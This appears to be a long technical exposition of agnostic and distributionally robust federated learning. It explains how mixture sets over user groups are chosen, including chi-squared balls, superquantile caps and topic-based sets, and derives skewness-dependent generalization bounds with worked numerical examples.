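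A developer who knows something about each group separately can give each share a lower limit $a_k$ and an upper limit $b_k$:

$$\Lambda = \{\lambda \in \Delta_p : a_k \le \lambda_k \le b_k \text{ for every } k\}.$$

Finding the worst mixture takes two steps:

1. Give every group its lower limit.
2. Give the remaining share to the group with the highest loss until it reaches its upper limit, then to the group with the next highest loss, and so on until nothing remains.

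No other mixture can have a higher loss. If a group is below its maximum share while a group with a lower loss is above its minimum, moving some share from the second group to the first raises the mixture's loss.

Suppose each share may differ from its training value by up to 20 percentage points. Group 1 then starts with its minimum share of 70% and group 2 with its minimum of 0%. The remaining 30% goes to group 2 because it has the higher loss, so the worst-mixture loss is $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1.5 = 0.8$.

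With three groups, the share left after the lower limits are met goes to the groups in order of loss, highest first. Suppose the losses are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0, and the limits on the groups' shares are 50–90%, 5–20% and 5–30%. The lower limits use up 60%. Of the remaining 40%, the second group takes 15 points and reaches its maximum, and the third takes the other 25. The worst mixture is 50%, 20% and 30%, with a loss of 0.85. Both of the harder groups are at their upper limits in this mixture. If the developer thinks they are unlikely to grow together, separate limits for each group are too cautious.

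### A chi-squared ball around the training mixture

Mohri and colleagues also consider a set that gives all the groups one shared budget for change. Write $q_k = m_k/m$ for group $k$'s share of the training data. The chi-squared divergence of a mixture from the training mixture adds up the squared changes in the shares, each divided by the training share, and the set contains every mixture whose divergence is at most a radius $\rho$:

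$$\Lambda_\rho = \Big\{\lambda \in \Delta_p : \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{(\lambda_k - q_k)^2}{q_k} \le \rho \Big\}.$$

Moving 20 percentage points of weight from group 1 to group 2 uses $0.04/0.9 + 0.04/0.1 \approx 0.444$ of the budget, and nine tenths of this comes from the smaller group. With a radius of 0.444, group 2's weight can therefore rise to 30%, and the worst-mixture loss is again 0.8.

There is also a formula that gives this loss directly. Let $\bar L = \sum_k q_k L_k$ be the average loss and $V = \sum_k q_k (L_k - \bar L)^2$ the variance between groups. Both sets of shares add up to one, so the changes $\lambda_k - q_k$ add up to zero, and subtracting the constant $\bar L$ from every loss makes no difference to the following sum:

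$$\sum_k \lambda_k L_k - \bar L = \sum_k (\lambda_k - q_k)(L_k - \bar L) = \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k - q_k}{\sqrt{q_k}} \cdot \sqrt{q_k}\,(L_k - \bar L).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the first factors' sum of squares times the square root of the second factors' sum of squares. These two sums are the divergence, which is at most $\rho$, and the variance $V$. The increase in loss is thus at most $\sqrt{\rho V}$. The mixture that reaches this bound is

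$$\lambda_k = q_k\Big(1 + \sqrt{\rho/V}\,(L_k - \bar L)\Big),$$

and as long as none of these weights is negative,

$$\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda_\rho} \sum_k \lambda_k L_k = \bar L + \sqrt{\rho V}.$$

In the example, $V = 0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$, so the worst-case loss over the ball is $0.6 + \sqrt{0.444 \times 0.09} = 0.8$. Training for the worst mixture in the ball therefore means minimizing the average loss plus a penalty for the spread in loss between groups.

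The condition on the weights is essential because if a group had a negative weight, the model could improve its score by doing worse on that group. With two groups, a weight becomes negative once the ball extends beyond the mixture made up entirely of the higher-loss group, which takes a radius above 9 in the example. With more groups, this can happen at a smaller radius. For three equal groups with losses of 0, 1 and 2 and a radius of 1, the formula gives a loss of 1.816, but the first group's weight would be negative. The true worst case gives the first group no weight and the other two about 21% and 79%, for a loss of 1.789. In general, the worst mixture gives each group a weight proportional to $q_k \max(0, L_k - \eta)$, where the threshold $\eta$ depends on the radius.

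Mohri and colleagues chose this divergence because it also determines how much data the protection requires. Using the ball to describe future users assumes that the training mixture is roughly right. In the earlier phone example, expensive phones made up 90% of the training data but 20% of use, which gives a divergence of about 5.4, roughly twelve times the radius that gave 30%. A developer who suspects a difference this large needs a much larger ball or one centred on a better estimate of the deployment mixture.

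### A cap on growth

The limit on a share can also be a multiple of the training share. Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2020), in *Device Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, define the conformity of a mixture as the smallest value of $q_k/\lambda_k$ over the groups, which in their work are individual devices. They protect the model against every mixture with a conformity of at least $\theta$:

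$$\Lambda = \{\lambda \in \Delta_p : \lambda_k \le q_k/\theta \text{ for every } k\}.$$

With $\theta = 1/3$, no share can more than triple. The filling procedure, with lower limits of zero, finds the worst mixture by raising group 2 from 10% to 30% and giving group 1 the remaining 70%. The loss is again 0.8. The cap also keeps large groups from disappearing. Here, group 1 can't fall below 70% because group 2 can't exceed 30%.

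The cap has a simple interpretation, which is that the future users resemble some part of the training population that makes up at least a fraction $\theta$ of it. The worst-mixture loss is the average loss of the worst-off third if $\theta = 1/3$. In the example, this third consists of all of group 2 and enough of group 1 to make up the difference, and its average loss is $(0.1 \times 1.5 + 0.233 \times 0.5)/0.333 = 0.8$. An average of this kind, over the upper tail of the losses, is a superquantile, also known as conditional value at risk or CVaR. Laguel and colleagues compute it as

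$$\min_{\eta}\; \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\theta} \sum_k q_k \max(0, L_k - \eta) \Big\},$$

which replaces the search over mixtures with a search for a single threshold. In the example the best threshold is 0.5, and the formula gives $0.5 + 3 \times 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.8$.

A cap makes it more practical to treat every client as a group. *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues, 2021) starts with $n$ equally weighted clients and lets no client's weight exceed $1/(\theta n)$. With 1,000 clients and $\theta = 0.1$, the worst mixture gives 1% to each of the 100 clients with the highest losses, whereas the worst mixture in the full simplex would give all the weight to one client. Clients whose losses are high by chance will still be overrepresented among the 100, but none of them can determine the result alone. *Superquantiles at Work*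 (2022) illustrates this with a regression on data from five devices, one of which follows a different trend. Ordinary federated training gives the least-squares fit to the pooled data, while the superquantile gives a compromise between the two trends that fits the unusual device better.

Limits in percentage points, the chi-squared ball and the cap all let group 2 grow from 10% to 30% in the example. With the same settings, they behave very differently for smaller and larger groups:

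| Training share of group 2 | Largest share with a rise of up to 20 points | Largest share with chi-squared radius 0.444 | Largest share with up to threefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 7.6% | 3% |
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 70% | 83% | 100% |

A threefold cap gives little protection to a group that is just starting to use a product, such as the speakers of a newly supported language. It doesn't limit a group that already makes up half the users, since that group's share can rise all the way to 100%.

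### A prior over mixtures

All these sets have a sharp edge. A mixture with 30% of group 2 counts in full, and one with 31% doesn't count at all. For the cross-entropy loss, Mohri and colleagues also propose a gradual version, in which the developer supplies a prior density $P(\lambda)$ that expresses how plausible each mixture is. Training then minimizes

$$\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\; \Big\{ \sum_k \lambda_k L_k + \log P(\lambda) \Big\}.$$

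A mixture now determines the result only if its loss is high and it is reasonably plausible. If $\log P$ is concave, finding that mixture is a standard concave maximization problem. This is still a worst-case rule, unlike Harsanyi's averaging over the possible mixtures.

The prior can strongly affect which mixture counts as the worst case. If all users belong to group 2, the loss is 0.9 higher than under the training mixture, so this population can outrank the training mixture only if its prior density is at least $e^{-0.9}$, or 41%, of the training mixture's. A developer who considers this population ten times less plausible than the training mixture has in effect ruled it out as the worst case.

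Mohri and colleagues' main training objective has the same form, though they derive it from their data requirements. It subtracts $\mu$ times the chi-squared divergence from the loss, which is equivalent to a prior density proportional to $e^{-\mu\chi^2}$. With $\mu = 0.225$, the worst mixture in the example has 30% of group 2, as with the ball. But if training reduces group 2's loss from 1.5 to 0.6, group 2's share of the worst mixture falls to 12% under the penalty and stays at 30% under the ball. With a prior, the worst mixture therefore moves back towards the training mixture as the groups' losses converge.

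### Sets without group labels

The developer may not know which groups matter, or may have no labels for them. Du, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-aware Agnostic Federated Learning*, therefore let the weight of each example depend on its input $x$:

$$r(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \alpha_j \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x - b_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big), \qquad 0 \le \alpha_j \le B .$$

Each term is a bump of width $\sigma$ around a centre $b_j$, and the coefficient $\alpha_j$ is its height. The weights must average one over the training data. Since the weighted loss is linear in the coefficients, linear programming can find the coefficients that maximise it. The allowed weights define an ambiguity set, which is the set of probability distributions a decision must be protected against, but these distributions are no longer mixtures of labelled groups.

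Suppose the inputs of the two groups in the 90/10 example form two tight clusters far apart, with one bump on each. Each bump's height is then the weight of that group's examples, and with $B = 3$ the worst case triples group 2's share to 30%. In their experiments, Du and colleagues centred 200 bumps on training data and set $B$ to 5. Where bumps overlap, their heights add up, so an example's weight can exceed $B$, and $B$ no longer directly caps how much a group's share can grow.

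Du and colleagues give two reasons for weighting examples instead of clients. One client's data can be diverse, and different clients can hold similar data that ought to get similar weights. For example, if the dialect in group 1 forms its own cluster and the bumps are narrow enough, the worst-case weighting can give it a larger share even if no one has labelled it. Replacing the bumps with functions that equal one on a single client's data and zero elsewhere recovers Mohri and colleagues' client weights.

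The method assumes that the same input has the same distribution of right answers on every client. It fails when groups disagree about the answer, as in the earlier coin example. All the examples there have the same input, so they all get the same weight, which must be one. The set of possible mixtures then contains only the training mixture, so the method offers no protection.

Letting weights vary too freely between examples causes problems. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) wanted a language model that would work on any sufficiently large part of its training text. If that part can be any collection of sentences, the worst case consists of the strangest ones, many of them ungrammatical. Training then makes bad sentences more probable and good ones less probable, even though nobody expects the model to face a population made up of such sentences.

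Oren and colleagues solved this by defining the set over topics. They sorted the sentences into ten topics without labels, using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds topics from words that tend to occur together. They then capped how much each topic's share could grow and kept the relative frequencies of sentences within each topic fixed. They also subtracted an estimate of each topic's unavoidable loss, calculated using a simple model of word pairs. Without this correction, training focused almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews however good the model is.

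They tested the method on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, using perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per word. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Ordinary training on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% news gave 43, and their method lowered this by 5.5 points, half of the gap. When they removed the topics and allowed any collection of sentences, perplexity rose above 80. The method did nearly as well with the ten topics as with the true labels, though reviews and news are easy to tell apart. The topics would probably not separate a dialect from the standard language if both covered the same subjects.

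### How wide to make the set

If a product already has users, past changes in each group's share can suggest limits on the mixture. Suppose group 2 made up 4%, 5%, 7% and 10% of users in the last four quarters. The next model will be used for two quarters, so the relevant changes are those over two quarters, from 4% to 7% and from 5% to 10%. The larger change was a rise of 5 points, a doubling, or a chi-squared divergence of 0.053, depending on the measure. The same change from the current 10% would give an upper limit of 15%, 20% or about 17%, with a worst-mixture loss of 0.65, 0.70 or 0.67, respectively. The record alone can't determine which measure to use. Doubling is the natural assumption if new users come by word of mouth, and a fixed number of points if they come from a steady sales campaign.

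The shares should be measured among all the people who use the product, since the devices that take part in training may be a biased sample. Four quarters contain only two such changes, and these overlap in time, so the larger one is weak evidence of how large a change could be. A launch in a new country can shift a group's share more than any change in the record. A planned launch is a reason to raise the limit for the affected group and leave the others unchanged, which is easier with separate limits than with a single radius.

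Oren and colleagues measured the effect of misjudging the set's width. They varied the share of reviews in the training text and always tested on reviews, so they knew the correct cap. Choosing the wrong cap typically raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points. When the training text was already all reviews, their widest setting, which let a topic's share grow up to fivefold, raised perplexity by 2 points compared with ordinary training. When reviews made up only 10% of the training text, every cap they tried did better than ordinary training. In this experiment, a set that was too wide did less harm than having no protection against a large shift.

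In Laguel and colleagues' approach, the server trains several models, each for a different conformity level, rather than settling on one width. Users choose among the models with a setting on their device. The server can't choose for them because it would need to see their data to measure how unusual that data is. A device could compare the models locally on its owner's data, but a few hundred examples may be too few to distinguish models that perform similarly. Each additional model also requires more training and communication.

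## Generalization bounds for an unknown mixture

Training over a wide mixture set also requires more data. If a group supplies only 50 training examples, a model can do well on them by luck and badly on new users from that group. This does little harm in average-loss training, where 50 examples carry little weight, but worst-mixture training can raise the group's weight to one, and the result then depends on those 50 examples.

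A generalization bound is a guarantee that, except with a small probability $\delta$ (5%, say), a model's expected loss exceeds its training loss by no more than a certain margin. For a single model chosen without looking at the data, this is like the margin of error in an opinion poll. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the average loss over 1,000 examples is more than 0.039 below the expected loss in at most 5% of samples.

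Training uses the data to choose the model, which makes the guarantee harder to establish. If you toss 1,000 fair coins ten times each, about one of them will come up heads every time, but that coin is still fair. Likewise, the model with the lowest training loss in a large class does well partly by luck. The margin therefore has to hold for every model in the class at once.

The bound also has to hold for every mixture in the set at once, because nobody knows which mixture the users will form, and the mixture that looks worst during training depends on the same sample as the model. If each of 1,000 mixtures had its own separate 95% guarantee, at least one of those guarantees could fail in nearly every sample.

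### Weighted Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. A coin toss gives each training example a plus or minus sign, and we search the class for the model whose losses are highest on the plus examples and lowest on the minus examples. Because the signs are unrelated to the data, a small class can't match them closely, but a very rich class can.

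In the weighted version that Mohri and colleagues use, each example counts as much as it does in the mixture. Group $k$ has weight $\lambda_k$ and $m_k$ examples, so each of its examples counts $\lambda_k/m_k$:

$$\mathfrak{R}_{\mathbf m}(\mathcal{G},\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\;\sum_{k,i}\sigma_{k,i}\,\frac{\lambda_k}{m_k}\,\ell_{k,i}(h)\Big].$$

Here $\ell_{k,i}(h)$ is the loss of model $h$ on example $i$ of group $k$, and $\sigma_{k,i}$ is that example's random sign. The sum is over all the examples, $\mathcal{G}$ is the family of losses that the models in $\mathcal{H}$ produce, and the expectation is over the samples and the signs.

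If the class contains a single model, the complexity is zero because the signs cancel on average. A class can also be rich enough to contain a model for every pattern of losses of 0 and $M$ on the sample. Whatever the signs, some model in that class has loss $M$ on every plus example and 0 on every minus example, so the complexity is $M/2$. The bound below contains twice the complexity, so for this class the margin is at least $M$ and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

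The weights matter because they can be concentrated on a few examples. Suppose two groups supply 9,000 and 1,000 examples. In an even mixture, each example from the small group counts nine times as much as one from the large group. A class that can fit the signs of just those 1,000 examples has therefore fit half the total weight.

### The 2019 bound and its proof

The training loss under the mixture $\lambda$, written $\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_\lambda(h)$, is the sum of the groups' average losses on their own examples, weighted by $\lambda$. Let $\mathfrak{s}(\lambda) = 1 + \chi^2(\lambda\,\|\,q)$, where $\chi^2(\lambda\,\|\,q)$ is the chi-squared divergence of $\lambda$ from the training mixture $q$. The skewness of the mixture set $\Lambda$, written $\mathfrak{s}(\Lambda)$, is the largest value of $\mathfrak{s}(\lambda)$ over $\lambda \in \Lambda$.

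A mixture set usually contains infinitely many mixtures, so the bound also uses a finite list $\Lambda_\epsilon$, called a cover. Every mixture in $\Lambda$ lies within $\epsilon$ of one on the list, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Theorem 2 of the 2019 preprint (Theorem 1 in the published version) concerns losses between 0 and $M$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it holds for every model $h$ in the class and every mixture $\lambda$ in $\Lambda$ that

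$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}_\lambda}(h) \;\le\; \widehat{\mathcal{L}}_\lambda(h) + 2\,\mathfrak{R}_{\mathbf m}(\mathcal{G},\lambda) + M\epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{\mathfrak{s}(\lambda)}{2m}\,\log\frac{|\Lambda_\epsilon|}{\delta}} .$$

Taking the maximum over $\lambda$ on both sides turns this into a bound on the worst-mixture loss. The proof has four steps:

1. Fix one mixture $\lambda$, and let $\Psi$ be the largest amount by which any model's expected loss exceeds its training loss. Replacing one example of group $k$ changes that group's average loss by at most $M/m_k$, so it changes the mixture's training loss, and hence $\Psi$, by at most $\lambda_k M/m_k$.
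2. McDiarmid's inequality concerns quantities that no single example can change much. If example $i$ can change $\Psi$ by at most $c_i$, then $\Psi$ exceeds its mean by $t$ or more with probability at most $\exp(-2t^2/\sum_i c_i^2)$. Group $k$ contributes $m_k$ terms of size $(\lambda_k M/m_k)^2$, so the sum is $M^2\sum_k \lambda_k^2/m_k$. Setting the probability to $\delta$ gives $t = M\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_k \tfrac{\lambda_k^2}{m_k}\log\tfrac1\delta}$.
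3. The mean of $\Psi$ is at most $2\,\mathfrak{R}_{\mathbf m}(\mathcal{G},\lambda)$. To see this, imagine a second sample of the same size. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the second sample leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can attach a random sign to each pair. Each of the two samples then contributes one copy of the complexity.
4. Apply the first three steps to every mixture in the cover, allowing each a failure probability of $\delta/|\Lambda_\epsilon|$. The total is then at most $\delta$. Moving from any other mixture to its neighbour in the cover changes the gap between expected and training loss by at most $M\epsilon$.

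Strictly, the last step gives the complexity and skewness of the neighbouring mixture, not of $\lambda$ itself, but the values for the two mixtures differ very little when $\epsilon$ is small.

What remains is to express the sum from step 2 as a skewness. Expanding the squares in the chi-squared divergence and using the fact that both sets of shares add up to one,

$$\sum_k\frac{(\lambda_k-q_k)^2}{q_k} = \sum_k\frac{\lambda_k^2}{q_k} - 2\sum_k\lambda_k + \sum_k q_k = \sum_k\frac{\lambda_k^2}{q_k} - 1 .$$

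So $\sum_k\lambda_k^2/q_k = \mathfrak{s}(\lambda)$. Since $m_k = m\,q_k$, it follows that

$$\sum_k \frac{\lambda_k^2}{m_k} = \frac{\mathfrak{s}(\lambda)}{m} .$$

In this part of the margin, then, $m$ examples are worth only $m/\mathfrak{s}(\lambda)$ examples drawn directly from the mixture $\lambda$.

### What skewness costs

With two groups that supply 90% and 10% of the data, $\mathfrak{s}(\lambda) = \lambda_1^2/0.9 + \lambda_2^2/0.1$. The table shows what happens with 10,000 examples as the mixture set lets the small group's share grow from 10%:

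| Largest share of the small group | Skewness | Equivalent number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (training mixture only) | 1 | 10,000 |
| 30% | 1.44 | 6,923 |
| 50% | 2.78 | 3,600 |
| 100% (whole simplex) | 10 | 1,000 |

Tripling the small group's share reduces the equivalent number of examples by about three tenths. Protecting against every mixture in the simplex reduces it by nine tenths, to the 1,000 examples that the small group supplied. In general, $\mathfrak{s}(\lambda)$ is $m/m_k$ when all users belong to group $k$, so the skewness of the simplex is $m/\min_k m_k$, and the equivalent number of examples is the size of the smallest group.

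(In the preprint and in the proceedings, Mohri and colleagues print the skewness of the simplex as $\max_k 1/m_k$. By their own definition skewness is never below one, so this must be the skewness divided by $m$.)

One experiment in "Agnostic Federated Learning" uses the Adult data, census records from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The smaller of its two groups is the 413 people with doctorates, out of 32,561 in the training data, so the skewness of the simplex is $32{,}561/413 \approx 79$. Leaving aside complexity and the cover of the simplex, the margin at $\delta = 5\%$ is 0.7 percentage points of error for the training mixture. It rises to 6.0 points if all users have doctorates, because only the 413 people with doctorates then count toward the margin.

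The tightness of the guarantee varies with the mixture because it depends on $\mathfrak{s}(\lambda)$. A developer can therefore train for the whole simplex and still have a tight guarantee for mixtures close to the training mixture. For example, if 2% of the Adult model's users turn out to hold doctorates, the skewness is 1.004. Only the smallest group limits the guarantee over the whole simplex, so if the developer can choose where to collect more examples, examples from that group would tighten it most.

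Two assumptions make these margins look better than they may be in practice. The first is that the loss never exceeds $M$, but cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the right answer a probability arbitrarily close to zero. If the developer keeps that probability at or above one in a million, $M$ is 13.8 and every margin grows in proportion. The second is that a group's examples are independent draws, but when a group is a pool of phones, 300 messages from one owner resemble each other. We can repair the proof by replacing all of one phone's data at a time instead of a single example. If all phones hold equally many examples, the number of phones then replaces the number of examples in the margin.

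### The complexity term

Skewness also enters through the complexity. Lemma 3 of the preprint covers losses that take only the values $-1$ and $+1$, such as right and wrong answers from a yes-or-no classifier. It uses the VC dimension $d$, which is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. For instance, straight lines can separate three suitably placed points in the plane into any two sets, but cannot do so for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. The lemma gives

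$$\mathfrak{R}_{\mathbf m}(\mathcal{G},\Lambda) \le \sqrt{2\,\mathfrak{s}(\Lambda)\,\frac{d}{m}\,\log\frac{em}{d}} ,$$

where the left side is the largest complexity over the mixtures in $\Lambda$.

In the proof, each model's weighted losses on the sample form a vector with $m$ entries. Every entry for group $k$ is plus or minus $\lambda_k/m_k$, so the vector has length $\sqrt{\sum_k \lambda_k^2/m_k} = \sqrt{\mathfrak{s}(\lambda)/m}$ for every model. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $d$ produces at most $(em/d)^d$ different vectors. By Massart's lemma, the expected maximum of $N$ randomly signed sums is at most the vectors' length times $\sqrt{2\log N}$. Substituting the length above and $N = (em/d)^d$ gives the result.

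A linear classifier with nine input features has $d = 10$. With the earlier 10,000 examples, the complexity part of the margin on its error rate is 13 percentage points for the training mixture and 40 for the simplex, so even this simple classifier gets a weak guarantee. Such bounds are more useful for showing how the margin depends on the groups than for certifying a particular model.

Ro and colleagues combined the two results into one bound for the simplex that depends on the size of the smallest group. They replaced the logarithm of the cover's size with about $p\log(1/\epsilon)$, which grows with the number of groups, $p$. Suppose each of a million phones is a group with 300 examples. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, this term alone makes the margin more than 100 times the largest possible loss. Pooling the phones into 20 regions of 15 million examples each reduces the term's contribution to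 about 0.0025 times the largest loss, if the examples are independent.

### Bounding each group separately

For the whole simplex, there is a way to avoid the cover. Theorem 10 in the preprint's appendix applies an ordinary bound to each group, with a failure probability of $\delta/p$ per group. With probability $1-\delta$ all $p$ bounds hold, and averaging them with the weights $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}_\lambda}(h) \le \widehat{\mathcal{L}}_\lambda(h) + \sum_{k=1}^{p}\lambda_k\left(2\,\mathfrak{R}^k_{m_k}(\mathcal{G}) + M\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m_k}\log\frac{p}{\delta}}\right),$$

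where $\mathfrak{R}^k_{m_k}(\mathcal{G})$ is the complexity measured on group $k$ alone.

Theorem 10 adds up the groups' margins as if every group's sample were misleading in the same direction. Theorem 2 uses the fact that errors in independent samples partly cancel, so its terms are never larger, apart from the logarithms. With $p$ equally large groups and equal weights, the difference is a factor of $\sqrt{p}$. When all the weight is on one group, nothing can cancel, and the two theorems differ only in their logarithms. The logarithm in Theorem 10 depends on the number of groups, $p$, while the one in Theorem 2 depends on the size of the whole cover, which can be exponential in $p$.

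As an example, take 20 groups of 1,000 examples each, a classifier with $d = 10$, $\delta = 5\%$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. A cover of the simplex then needs roughly $10^{40}$ mixtures. The full margins, in percentage points of error, are:

| Mixture set | Theorem 2 | Theorem 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training mixture only | 10 | 39 |
| No group's share more than doubles | 21 | 39 |
| Whole simplex | 64 | 39 |

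Theorem 2 is tighter for narrow sets around the training mixture, and Theorem 10 is tighter for the simplex. Without the complexity terms, Theorem 10 is also tighter on the Adult data. It gives a margin of 6.7 points for doctorate holders, while Theorem 2 gives about 10.5 with $\epsilon = 1/\sqrt{m}$, the simple default that Mohri and colleagues suggest.

They leave open whether some bound improves on both theorems. The cover can be avoided at least in the middle row. For a fixed model, the gap between expected and training loss is linear in $\lambda$, so it is largest at an extreme point of the mixture set, and the bound only needs to hold at those points. The set in which no share more than doubles has 184,756 extreme points, in each of which half the groups have a share of 10% and the rest have none. The argument reduces the margin for this set from 21 points to 16. For the simplex, the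 extreme points are the 20 single groups, and the argument gives the same 39-point margin as Theorem 10. It doesn't help with a chi-squared ball, because the ball's curved surface can have infinitely many extreme points.

The preprint also compares its bound with one that Liu, Zhou and Luo published in 2015 for a single fixed mixture. The margin in the 2015 bound grows with the largest weight on any one example. Suppose one of 10,000 examples is the only member of its group, and the group has a 1% share of the mixture. In the newer bound, that example roughly doubles the skewness, so the sample counts as about 5,000 examples. In the 2015 bound, if the sample size $m$ grows while the group still has one example and its share shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, the complexity term stays constant.

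### Can the dependence on skewness be avoided?

An upper bound can be loose, so a large skewness in the formula doesn't prove that skewed mixtures are hard to learn. In the preprint, Mohri and colleagues promised a matching lower bound in the final version. In the proceedings, they write that such a bound follows from an earlier theorem, but give no proof. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) studies a learner whose training data come from a distribution $Q$ and whose users come from another distribution $P$. The learner corrects for this difference by weighting each example $x$ by $P(x)/Q(x)$.

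Their lower bound depends on $d_2$, the average squared weight under $Q$. If the class contains a model that is wrong on every input, and the weights meet a mild condition, then with some small fixed probability the expected and training losses of some model differ by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_2 - 1}{4m}} .$$

In a mixture of groups with known membership, an example from group $k$ has weight $\lambda_k/q_k$. The average squared weight is $\sum_k q_k(\lambda_k/q_k)^2 = \sum_k\lambda_k^2/q_k$, which equals $\mathfrak{s}(\lambda)$. If all users belong to the small group in the 90/10 example with 10,000 examples, the lower bound is therefore 0.015.

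The result doesn't carry over directly, though. Cortes and colleagues assume one pooled random sample, in which the number of examples from each group is random. The training loss of their always-wrong model varies only because these numbers vary. In agnostic federated learning the group sizes are fixed, so this model's training loss is exactly 1, the same as its expected loss.

A different model restores the connection. Suppose its answers are right half the time in every group, like guesses. Its average error on group $k$ has variance $1/(4m_k)$, so its training loss under $\lambda$ has standard deviation

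$$\sqrt{\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k^2}{4m_k}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathfrak{s}(\lambda)}{4m}} ,$$

or 0.016 in the example. The uncertainty in estimating a noisy model's loss thus really does grow with the square root of the skewness, and no cleverer proof can remove it. This concerns how well the sample measures a loss. How close a learner can come to the best model is a harder question.

Experiments by Cortes and colleagues show that weighting can work badly when the training data barely cover the users' data. They trained linear classifiers on synthetic points from two clusters and tested them on a different pair of clusters. When the training clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the test clusters, weighting worked well and the error fell quickly as the sample grew. When they were 0.3 times as wide, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples. In that case $d_2$ is infinite, and a few points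 at the edge of the training clusters receive enormous weights and almost entirely determine the outcome.

### From the bound to a chi-squared penalty

The margin grows with skewness, so the bound suggests keeping skewness low during training. In the preprint, Mohri and colleagues first restrict nature to mixtures whose skewness is at most some limit $r$. This leaves the part of the mixture set that lies inside a chi-squared ball of radius $r-1$ around the training mixture. They then replace the limit with a price $\mu$ per unit of divergence:

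$$\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\;\max_{\lambda\in\operatorname{conv}(\Lambda)}\;\Big\{\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_\lambda(h) + \gamma\lVert h\rVert - \mu\,\chi^2(\lambda\,\|\,q)\Big\}.$$

Here $\operatorname{conv}(\Lambda)$ is the convex hull of the mixture set. The term $\gamma\lVert h\rVert$, which grows with the size of the model's parameters, limits the model's complexity. The last term penalizes nature for moving towards mixtures for which there is little data. In the earlier example with the 90/10 groups, $\mu = 0.225$ limited the small group's share to 30%, which keeps the skewness at 1.44 instead of 10.

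The proceedings version of Mohri and colleagues' paper has a plus sign before $\mu\chi^2$. This is defensible as a literal reading of the bound, which adds a larger margin to the training loss for more skewed mixtures. But the plus sign has nearly the opposite effect to a minus sign. When $\lambda$ ranges over the whole simplex, it adds $\mu(1/q_k - 1)$ to each group's loss, which is 0.025 for the large group and 2.025 for the small one when $\mu = 0.225$. Training would then favour the small group until its loss was 2 lower than the large group's. For a loss between 0 and 1, and ignoring complexity, the groups' margins actually differ by about 0.026, so with a plus sign $\mu$ would have to be around 0.003 to match this. The minus sign also makes the objective concave in $\lambda$, so the game between learner and nature has an equilibrium when the loss is convex.

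With the minus sign, the penalty gives up some protection against populations far from the training mixture in order to rely more on losses that can be measured well. Cortes and colleagues tested a similar tradeoff in their clusters by sorting the examples by weight into bands and giving every example in a band the band's average weight. With the wider training clusters, this method needed fewer examples than the exact weights to reach a low error. Capping the largest weights made no difference until the cap affected the top 1% of weights, and then the error rose.

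A penalty that guards against small samples should weaken as data accumulate, because the margin shrinks with $1/\sqrt{m}$. More data is not a reason to weaken a penalty based on a belief about future users, since a million more examples from today's phones provide little information about who will buy a phone next year. If a developer tunes a single $\mu$ for both purposes, the right value should change as the sample grows.

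### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly changes how the bound measures complexity and keeps the dependence on the smallest group. Tharakan and Fischione (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Fair and Personalized Decentralized Learning under Communication Constraints*, prove a PAC-Bayes bound for the worst mixture. Bounds of this type describe the outcome of training as a probability distribution $Q$ over models. They compare it with a distribution $\Pi$ that the developer fixed before seeing the data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\Pi)$, which is small when the data have moved $Q$ only a little. With $n$ clients, losses between 0 and 1 and the whole simplex, the margin on the average worst-mixture loss of models drawn from $Q$ is

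$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\Pi) + \ln n + \ln(1/\delta)}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{8\,m_{\min}} ,$$

where $m_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest client's dataset and $\tau$ is a number that the developer chooses in advance. At the best $\tau$, this equals $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\Pi) + \ln(n/\delta))/(2m_{\min})}$.

If training leaves $Q$ equal to $\Pi$, this is Theorem 10's margin for the smallest group without the complexity term. With two groups, the smaller of which has 413 examples, a divergence of 20 gives a margin of 0.17. For a neural network, this can be a large improvement over a bound that uses a VC dimension in the millions, provided training ends close to a distribution that the developer could have specified beforehand. For narrower mixture sets, Tharakan and Fischione replace $m_{\min}$ with the smallest value of $1/\sum_k(\lambda_k^2/m_k)$ over the set. This value is $m/\mathfrak{s}(\Lambda)$,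 the equivalent number of examples from the 2019 bound, and using it brings back the penalty for covering the mixture set.

Theorem 10's method is also still in use. *Hybrid Federated Learning for Multimodal Fusion under Missing Modalities and Site Heterogeneity* (2026) gives a bound for the worst of $S$ sites by letting the bound at each site fail with probability $\delta/S$. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (2026) surrounds each client's data with a ball of similar distributions, which also protects against change within a client. The worst mixture is again a single client, the one with the highest loss inside its own ball. The 2019 theory handles users outside the mixture set more crudely, by increasing the margin by $M$ times their distance from the nearest mixture.

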